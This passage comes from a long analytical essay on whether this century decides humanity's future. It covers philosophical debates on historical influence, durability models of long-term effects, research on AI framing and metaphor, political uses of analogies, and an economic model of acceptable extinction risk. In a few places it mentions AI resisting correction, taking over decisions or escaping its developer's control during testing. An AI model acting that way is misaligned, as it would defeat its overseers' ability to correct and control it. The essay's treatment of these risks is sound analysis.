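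In a reply beneath MacAskill's 2019 essay, Ord argues that the starting probabilities should be higher for early centuries rather than equal for all, because some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in one century, no later century can decide its future.

Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if a decisive event has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. He would rather count human lives than years, because a crowded century offers more chances for something decisive to happen. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to roughly 5%. His preferred version of the rule gives half that.

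MacAskill replied that the answer depends on when the count begins. Counting centuries since farming began in about 10,000 BCE gives about 1 in 122 instead of 1 in 2,002. The rule also gives strange results for other superlatives. The first human would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. And if exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential should add up to 100%, but the rule gives a total of 75%.

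Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method seems to imply that extinction next century is almost impossible, simply because the future could be very long.

Ord's 5% is the chance that something irreversible happens, while MacAskill wants the chance that people now are better placed than anyone later to do good. An irreversible event that nobody could prevent would raise Ord's number but not MacAskill's. Ord's approach seems better for judging whether this century could settle the future, though his 5% is very rough because it is sensitive to the starting date. It is still enough to show that MacAskill's one in a million isn't a neutral starting point.

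Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a different objection, which is that MacAskill's question assumes humanity will survive. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars, whereas Parfit thought our era was decisive because we might not survive it. If we knew that humanity would survive, there would be no reason to work on preventing extinction.

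Allowing for extinction changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, including this one. To find the chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining, we work out the chance in each case and weight it by the probability of that case. If this is the last century, it is certainly the most influential one left, which contributes 10% × 1. The long future adds 90% × 1/1,000,000, so the total is just over 10%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would give a far lower and incorrect answer.

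This correction is sound, but it doesn't show that people can do much. Most of the 10% comes from worlds where humanity dies out, and our century ranks first in those worlds only because there are no later centuries of human history to compare it with. That ranking matters for decisions to the extent that somebody could have prevented the extinction.

MacAskill's second argument does not depend on starting probabilities. He says that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity, so that person would have done better to pass money on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass our money on to people who will know more.

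Mogensen objects that MacAskill's argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent creating more altruists as investment, but apparently counts other lasting changes in values as direct spending. That makes it hard to classify persuading people in 1600 that courts should not use torture, and the classification affects how influential 1600 looks. The argument also assumes that later people will still be able to act. If AI could lock in the future before then, their greater knowledge wouldn't help.

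### Why the claim depends on lock-in

The strong claim that this century decides the long-run future requires lock-in, an outcome that later generations cannot reverse. If they could reverse it, ours would be only one influential century among many. Extinction is the clearest case of lock-in. The other main possibility is that some group, or an AI system, gains the power to keep its values in force indefinitely. As the opening section noted, history offers few examples of lock-in that lasted even for centuries.

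High risk now isn't enough either, because the risk must also fall later. On the "time of perils" view, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become able to destroy itself but will become safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 10% a century forever, humanity could expect to last only about ten centuries, and surviving this one would gain far less than billions of years.

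Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how long an effect lasts. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, which Tarsney takes to start 1,000 years from now. His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. One buys vitamin A supplements in poor countries and saves about 333 lives. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years.

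Later events can cancel the second grant's effect in two ways. A new catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere, so the universe would have had a civilisation even without the grant.

Call the yearly rate of such events *r*. If the rate is constant, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Adding up that chance over all future years gives the expected duration of the effect:

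∫ e^(−*rt*) dt = 1/*r*, with *t* running from zero to infinity.

A cancelling rate of 1% a year therefore gives an expected duration of 100 years, and a rate of 0.01% gives 10,000 years. The table also shows Tarsney's estimates of the survival grant's value, where a value of 1 means it does as much good as the vitamin grant.

| Cancelling events per year | Expected duration | Value if humans stay on Earth | Value if humans settle other stars |
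|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |

Settling other stars adds so much value because the settled region expands in every direction. A civilisation with ten times as long to expand can reach about 1,000 times as many stars, and it lasts ten times as long, so the value rises about 10,000-fold between the last two rows. The survival grant beats the vitamin grant if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years when humans settle other stars, or about once in 83 million years when they stay on Earth.

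Those thresholds depend on deliberately pessimistic guesses. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, it would raise its chance of surviving by only one percentage point. He credits a $1 million grant with a proportional share of that gain, which is two chances in 100 trillion. If the grant instead raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future Earth held 100 times as much well-being as today's, the Earth-bound threshold would be about once in 170 years.

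Uncertainty about the rate also favours the long-term option. If *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the expected duration is the average of 100 and 10,000 years, or 5,050 years. Averaging the rates first would give only 198 years. So a modest chance that civilisation becomes very stable can account for most of the expected duration. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism mostly holds up under his test, but it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

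Under the model, Karnofsky's last step is demanding. For a civilisation to last a billion years on average, the yearly rate of events that end it must be no more than one in a billion. Perhaps AI could make a society that stable by guarding it against every rival and never changing its aims. But that prediction is separate from the prediction of rapid scientific progress, which could just as easily produce new ways for a society to fail.

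The same arithmetic applies to ordinary policies. Suppose a country passes an AI safety law this year. Each year there is a 2% chance that a later government repeals it, and a 3% chance that the country would have passed a similar law that year anyway. Together these give about a 5% chance each year that the law stops making a difference, so its effect lasts about 20 years on average. That could be long enough to matter if transformative AI arrives within those 20 years and its effects last. Without some kind of lock-in, though, the law's direct effect will be gone long before the far future.

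### Beliefs about how history moves

Much of this debate depends on whether technological change will keep accelerating. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace disagreements about the size of AI's impact to beliefs about history that people held long before modern AI. They leave aside whether the impact will be good. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Certainty varies within each camp.

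The historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal production doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity" was coming, though how it would happen was less certain. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines whatever the danger.

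The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn this expectation into a general law. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

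Fisher and Severini think that such beliefs also affect more cautious forecasts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of AI experts instead. But many of those experts may have absorbed the same ideas, and if so, their answers partly reflect the assumption that the surveys seem to test. This suspicion is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini don't measure how many respondents held such views or how much those views affected their answers.

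The sceptics' curves have problems too. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, has fitted S-curves to a wide range of trends. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it. An S-curve suits a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but nobody knows the upper limit of technology as a whole. Fitting an S-curve to technology assumes that its growth will level off, which is the point in dispute.

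According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate takes a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They think science can't settle these questions, and that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof because they need favourable answers to all of them. That burden is lighter than it looks, because AI could transform society within 20 years even if progress then stopped. Transformationalists therefore don't need exponential growth to continue for ever, although Kurzweil's version of the view does require it.

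Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects will probably unfold over decades. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the term allows for large effects. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful products, and widespread adoption. Adoption takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control of AI.

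Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they still expect human institutions to determine how fast society changes. So they accept much of what Karnofsky says about capability but reject how quickly he expects the effects to follow.

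### What the progress of 2026 has tested

Fisher and Severini report that some sceptics, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, had suggested that AI trained on human work might only reproduce what humans can already do. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this argument. By November 2026, an AI system had helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to solve for over 150 years. Philosophers can still dispute whether the system understands mathematics, but its economic and scientific effects don't depend on the answer.

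The year's results also support Karnofsky's argument about automated science, at least for research with checkable answers. But PASTA would have to do far more than prove theorems, such as designing studies and judging which questions are worth asking. METR's November update suggests that AI still lagged at such work, which fits what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. One year's results are weak evidence of how long that gap will last.

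Their prediction about institutions has been tested much less. It concerns what happens after a capability exists, so fast improvement in AI doesn't contradict it. The prediction would look doubtful if hospitals, courts and factories reorganised themselves around AI within a few years, or if AI did most of the reorganising. It would look more likely if AI could do most office work by 2030 and the economy still grew at its usual rate.

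Of the dates predicted by grand theories of history, Adams's has passed without infinite progress, and Kurzweil's is still about two decades away. A few years of rapid AI progress fit the steep part of an S-curve as well as they fit an endless exponential. No event in 2026 tested whether a civilisation could remain stable for a billion years, or whether later centuries will matter less than ours. So a mathematician who doubled her estimate of the chance of transformative AI after the Riemann proof would have no direct reason to change her mind about either question.

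### Which decisions need the strong claim

Most decisions about AI need only the weaker claim that it may bring very large changes within a few decades. A government that requires safety tests for dangerous models, or plans support for people who lose their jobs, needs to know whether the harm is reasonably likely and whether the policy would reduce it. It can judge both without knowing whether the year 5000 will matter more than 2050.

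Even the case for preventing extinction rarely depends on the strong claim that this century decides the long-run future. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. Many governments would consider that worth a great deal of money even if they gave no weight to future generations.

The far future matters to a decision when a policy does great harm now and reduces the risk of extinction only slightly. Suppose that delaying AI for ten years would lead to ten million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points. If it cut the chance by only 0.001 points, only the value of future generations could justify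 it, and the case would then depend on how long humanity would last if it survived.

A donor's choice between spending now and saving depends more directly on comparing centuries than any other decision does. At a 5% return after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who expects equally good opportunities later has a strong reason to wait. Even for this decision, the donor only has to compare the present with times when the money could be spent, perhaps the next 1,000 years rather than the next billion. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting remains strong over that shorter period, because in many later centuries the economy will also be growing fast and people will still live on a single planet. A donor who expects AI to lock in the future by 2050 should spend before then. One who expects AI to transform the economy without locking in the future might reasonably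 save some of the money.

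## How historical framings change opinions and policy

Most decisions about AI can be made without claiming that this century is the most important, but politicians and campaigners keep comparing AI with the atomic bomb and the Industrial Revolution. These comparisons could change what people think or do even if they are poor forecasts. Researchers can measure a change of opinion with a ten-minute survey, but it is much harder to find out why a government acted.

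### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often complain that stories of AI wiping out humanity draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that makes this complaint and calls for people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style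 of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

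This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about governments. A survey participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

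The claim about governments also depends on several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses one version, in which talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy discussions. For this version to hold, the executives would have to be prominent because of that talk, and their prominence would have to displace work on present harms. Companies also have their own reasons to discuss present harms, since those harms can damage their brands.

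A text's subject seems to affect opinions more than its wording does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 people read passages about AI with or without language that attributes human abilities to it. The wording made no substantial difference to their views. A separate text about AI's dangers did change views, so the participants were open to persuasion.

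### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested more policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted to tackle causes such as poverty. Only 3% of participants said the metaphor had influenced them most.

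Follow-up experiments suggested that the metaphor worked by shaping how people understood the rest of the report. Changing a single word at the start was enough to change their suggestions. But when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report, their suggestions didn't differ between the two words. In another version, people chose what to investigate further, and the metaphor affected their choices when it came at the beginning of the report but not at the end. If briefings work the same way, calling AI an arms race on the first page may change how an official interprets the rest.

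Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), however, found that the metaphors made no detectable difference. The four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* included a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw.

The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) that people saw neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the policy options, as enforcement in 2011 but as social reform by 2014. Once the researchers reclassified that option, people who read the "beast" version were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the other team's largest experiment and in a new one. Under the old classification, the combined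 data showed an effect in the opposite direction.

The finding is fragile because relabeling one answer reverses it, although the researchers had surveyed a separate group about the label. They also ran a cleaner test with only two options, more street patrols or better education. The table compares the results.

| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
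| Own suggestions, several metaphorical phrases (2011) | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Own suggestions, one metaphorical word (2011) | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| First choice from five policies, old classification (2014) | 1,026, a third with a neutral text | 53% | 55% |
| Choice between two policies (2015) | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In the 2015 test, the metaphor shifted answers by about eight points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. A small German study, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), also reported an effect, but it was significant only on a one-sided test that excluded the quarter of answers mixing both kinds of policy.

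*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, a metaphor moved people's opinions toward its position by 0.11 standard deviations compared with a neutral message. If opinions follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the metaphor ended up closer to its position than about 54% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

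Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04, while messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as reporting an election as a contest of strategy, had an effect of 0.22. A speech that presents AI as a new industrial revolution and draws lessons from the old one is closer to the second kind, so it may persuade more than a passing phrase. However, the effect of such messages was only about half as large for topics in science and education as for other topics.

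### From opinions to behaviour

Changing someone's survey answers may not change their vote, their donations or the law. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do across the studies they combined, and none of those studies measured actual political behaviour. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) reviewed 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing framings, as people who follow AI news do.

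Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article analyses only the ratings. The difference matters to campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

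The idea of an AI race with China shows that a framing can be only loosely tied to a policy preference. President Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said that being the AI leader was important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's.

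Yet most voters don't conclude that safety rules should be loosened. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These are polls, not experiments, and answers to forced choices depend on the wording. But they suggest that many people who agree there is a race still reject the policy it is usually used to justify.

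Warnings about racing may be just as loosely connected to policy. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment on the dangers of an arms race between the two countries and concludes that anyone who communicates those dangers has to explain the policy trade-offs.

### How officials use analogies

Unlike survey participants, leaders have advisers, rivals and files of evidence, and they may quote history only to defend a choice they have already made. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong looked for a way to tell whether historical analogies shaped a decision or were only used to justify it.

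President Johnson's advisers considered options from withdrawal to much heavier bombing, and chose to send ground troops and increase the bombing gradually. Khong argues that the comparison with the Korean War best explains this choice. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had joined that war when American troops advanced towards its border, which suggested that too much force would be dangerous. The other favourite comparison, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938, could explain why the Americans intervened but not why they limited the force they used.

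So an analogy probably influenced a decision if it explains why officials chose one option over the others they considered, and if they also relied on it in private. This is not proof, because officials who feared China for other reasons might have found Korea a convenient example. Johnson also heard the opposite case from George Ball, a senior diplomat, who listed ways in which South Vietnam differed from South Korea and pointed to France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam. Ball lost the argument, so pointing out the differences is not always enough to change a decision.

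In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May give officials a routine for criticizing historical comparisons. They advise officials to first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. Then, for each past case that comes to mind, officials should list its similarities to the present and its differences before discussing what to do.

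One of their examples is swine flu. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a flu virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. A list of differences from 1918 would have shown that the virus had not spread beyond the army base and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many people in 1918. The list might have persuaded officials to make the vaccine but wait for more cases before using it, even though it would not have shown that the virus was harmless.

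Some leaders also have a general theory of how history moves. *Everyman His Own Philosopher of History*, an essay on foreign policy, cites Steve Bannon, a strategist for Donald Trump, who admired a book claiming that American history runs in cycles of about 80 years and that the country would pass through a great crisis before 2025. The essay calls the theory baseless. It also describes Woodrow Wilson's religious belief in progress, but leaves open how much that belief affected his decisions. A theory of history is harder to test than a specific analogy because it rarely favours one option over another. Someone who expects a crisis could prepare for it, try to prevent it or welcome it.

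### Where metaphors enter AI policy

Metaphors can also affect policy long before a leader makes a decision. *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including "the new electricity", a weapon of mass destruction and a fourth industrial revolution. It identifies five stages at which they can have an effect.

| Stage | Example from the review |
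|---|---|
| Invention and investment | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have kept engineers interested in them during an industry downturn |
| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code with legal text drew legal scholars into studying it |
| Choosing which problems to regulate | Vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers, but worked less well against "killer robots" |
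| Designing the policy | Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development |
| Applying the law | Artists suing AI companies call image generators "collage tools", while critics of that comparison prefer an inspector who measures artworks |

The influence is probably clearest at the last stage, because judges in many countries have to reason from earlier cases. Copyright law applies if a court accepts that an image generator stores compressed copies of pictures, but it may not if the court accepts that the generator only measures them. At the earlier stages, a metaphor's effect is harder to separate from other causes, such as the better batteries that also helped electric cars.

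The stages also suggest why small experimental effects don't rule out large effects on policy. A metaphor that moves the average voter by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely decide an election. But if it leads one official to model a new agency on nuclear inspectors instead of climate scientists, the agency may keep that design for decades.

### Four official uses of history

In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded that scientists had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war" and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini, who recount this response, object that he made a divided field appear united.

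Guterres set up an advisory body on AI that October. He had announced in 2020 that he intended to create one, so the idea can't have come from the statement, though the statement may well have made governments more willing to support it. Guterres had spoken favourably of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in 2025. They look more like the institutions for climate change. By Khong's test, the nuclear comparison helped to get attention but didn't determine which institutions were chosen.

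President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform and to pick at least 20 scientific problems to work on.

The comparison looks more like a justification for the programme than a cause of it. The department had proposed a similar programme in 2024, under President Biden. Several of its laboratories began as part of the Manhattan Project, so the comparison was obvious. It may still have helped the programme win support. Hatz notes that in 2024 people were already calling for a government AI effort like the Manhattan Project.

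Neustadt and May's list of similarities and differences can be applied to the Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission. Both involve government laboratories, large machines and a foreign rival, but they differ in most of what made the Manhattan Project unusual. It was a secret wartime effort to build one weapon, with almost unlimited funds, and the government owned the result. The Genesis Mission covers many fields and works with private companies, which own most of the leading AI models. The order didn't provide new money by itself.

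Pope Leo XIV cited the Industrial Revolution in May 2025 to explain his choice of name. He told the cardinals that Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with an 1891 letter on workers' rights, and that the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and new developments in AI. Choosing a name is a small decision, but the evidence that history influenced it is unusually direct, because he gave the comparison as his main reason. The comparison also drew attention to human dignity, justice and labour rather than extinction or national power. However, the speech made no rules, and a pope with a long-standing interest in workers might have chosen the same concerns without the comparison.

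British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on November 30, 2026 that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in a speech his office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand". He announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human control of AI.

A tipping point is a good reason to act soon, so it may have affected the timing, but it does less to explain what Burnham chose. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. Someone who believed that control could slip away within months might have preferred a national law, because it needed only one parliament's approval. Burnham may have thought that such a law would achieve little if other countries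 carried on developing AI. Either choice depended on a view about which governments could control AI, and that view doesn't follow from believing in a tipping point.

### Attention and wider options

Dramatic framings seem to help mainly by drawing attention. In 2023 officials in the White House and Downing Street began discussing the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. ChatGPT's popularity would have brought AI to ministers' attention anyway, but probably with less emphasis on catastrophe.

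A sense of crisis can also make people consider options they would normally dismiss. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, an idea that would have seemed naive in ordinary times. The Baruch Plan for such control failed, but AI researchers can still adapt the idea behind it. One recent proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" and would combine safety rules, shared benefits and limits on selling chips to countries that don't take part.

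There is less evidence that early warnings lead to useful preparation. The physicist Leó Szilárd saw the danger of atomic weapons years before anyone could build them, and tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research secret. According to a study that Hatz reviews, his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Secrecy can also do harm by making it harder for governments to think through decisions or trust one another.

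### Racing, fatalism and ordinary remedies

The most serious objection to grand historical framings is that they encourage governments and companies to race to develop AI. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AI will transform society also come to believe that they must develop it first. A simple calculation shows when the second belief follows from the first.

Suppose a government could finish an AI project a year sooner by skipping safety tests, and that skipping them would add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of skipping the tests is $20 billion. If officials value a year's lead at $10 billion, they should run the tests. If they decide that the winner will dominate the century and value the lead at $100 billion, they should skip them. But someone who thinks AI is that powerful may also expect a worse disaster. If the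 disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected cost is $200 billion, and they should run the tests after all. So believing that AI will be transformative isn't enough to justify a race. In this example, skipping the tests makes sense only if the framing multiplies the value of the lead by more than twice as much as it multiplies the expected cost of a disaster.

Talk of a race with China tends to emphasize what the loser would suffer over the risk of accidents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that the arms-race framing has limited regulation in the United States and reduced international efforts to statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher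 at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

These quotations show that politicians and lobbyists find the race useful as an argument, but not how much regulation Congress would have passed without it. Companies that oppose regulation could make other arguments, such as the cost to small firms, and some officials have real grounds to worry about China's military use of AI. But Cruz's argument is directly about a choice between policies, so it passes Khong's test better than the Manhattan Project comparison does.

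A race can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 there was strong evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because of this. GovAI warns that exaggerating China's AI abilities could worsen tensions. In a model that Hatz describes, competition is particularly dangerous when rivals are closely matched, so a false belief that the other side is just behind could do damage.

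Fatalism is another risk. If people believe that history is heading towards a fixed end, they may see no point in trying to change it. *Everyman His Own Philosopher of History* quotes Barack Obama, who wrote that belief in destiny encourages "resignation in the down-and-out and complacency among the powerful". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Of the 91 studies that Brugman and colleagues combined, only one measured whether people felt able to influence anything, and that one covered their perceived ability to find out the truth in politics. Belief in a fixed end could also motivate people. Karl Marx called the victory of the working class inevitable, and many of his followers worked hard to bring it about.

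Dramatic comparisons may also lead officials to neglect ordinary remedies, such as liability law, product testing and inspections. An official who thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon will naturally think of treaties first, although a court could already order a company to pay for the harm its chatbot caused. But ordinary comparisons can also hide problems. A regulator who thinks of AI as just another product may wait to act until a company puts it on sale, but an AI system could escape its developer's control before then, during testing.

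## Choosing policies when the long-run outcome is uncertain

Officials have to choose AI policies before anyone knows how AI will turn out, even if they distrust every comparison with Hiroshima or the steam engine. The standard method is to compare expected values. For each option, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. A $1 million safety test with a 1% chance of preventing a $500 million accident has an expected benefit of $5 million, so it is worth buying. People dispute both the probabilities and the values of AI's possible outcomes.

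### Extinction against abundance

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in exchange for explosive growth. In their model, catastrophe requires AI that can do all human work to arrive (probability p₁) and take over important decisions from people (p₂). Its goals must then either conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or fit at first but go wrong later in an AI that resists correction (p₄). The total risk is

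p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If such AI is certain to arrive, has a 50% chance of taking over, and p₃ and p₄ are both 20%, the risk is 10% + 8% = 18%.

Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest risk the planner would accept to have such AI. In their baseline, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without it and 30% a year with it. They discount future well-being by 3% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for about 5% as much as the same benefit today. If extinction would come immediately, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁, where W₀ is total discounted well-being without the AI and W₁ is the total with a safe one.

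The answer is 45% or about one in 100,000, depending on the formula used to convert consumption into well-being. The 45% comes from a logarithmic formula, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. The one in 100,000 comes from a formula that assumes more aversion to risk, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic. It sets well-being at 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to stay alive, so well-being can never exceed 1.

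Much of the gap comes from the assumed starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. Under the capped formula, that person already has 99.998% of the maximum possible well-being, so no amount of growth could justify more than a tiny risk. The table shows the acceptable risk for lower starting levels.

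| Starting consumption | Acceptable risk, no limit on well-being | Acceptable risk, capped well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times subsistence | 45% | 0.001% |
| 50 times subsistence | 68% | 1.1% |
| 10 times subsistence | 77% | 5.5% |

If staying alive costs about $940 a year, the same person starts at 50 times subsistence, and the capped formula allows a risk roughly a thousand times higher than the published one. A planner who thinks the risk is 10% should still refuse in every row of the last column, so the argument for caution holds. But no one should base policy on the figure of one in 100,000.

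The acceptable risk also depends on the growth rate. If AI raised growth only to 3.5% a year, as the median economist expected for the United States under rapid progress, the acceptable risk under the logarithmic formula would fall from 45% to about 5%. The baseline leaves out any reduction in deaths from disease, which would raise the acceptable risk, and any misuse of AI by people, which would lower it. Without discounting, the comparison no longer works, because a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value and any other future has finite value.

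Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, under the logarithmic formula, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner compare such figures with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that society invests far too little. That may well be right, but the case for spending more also depends on how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk, which their model doesn't estimate.

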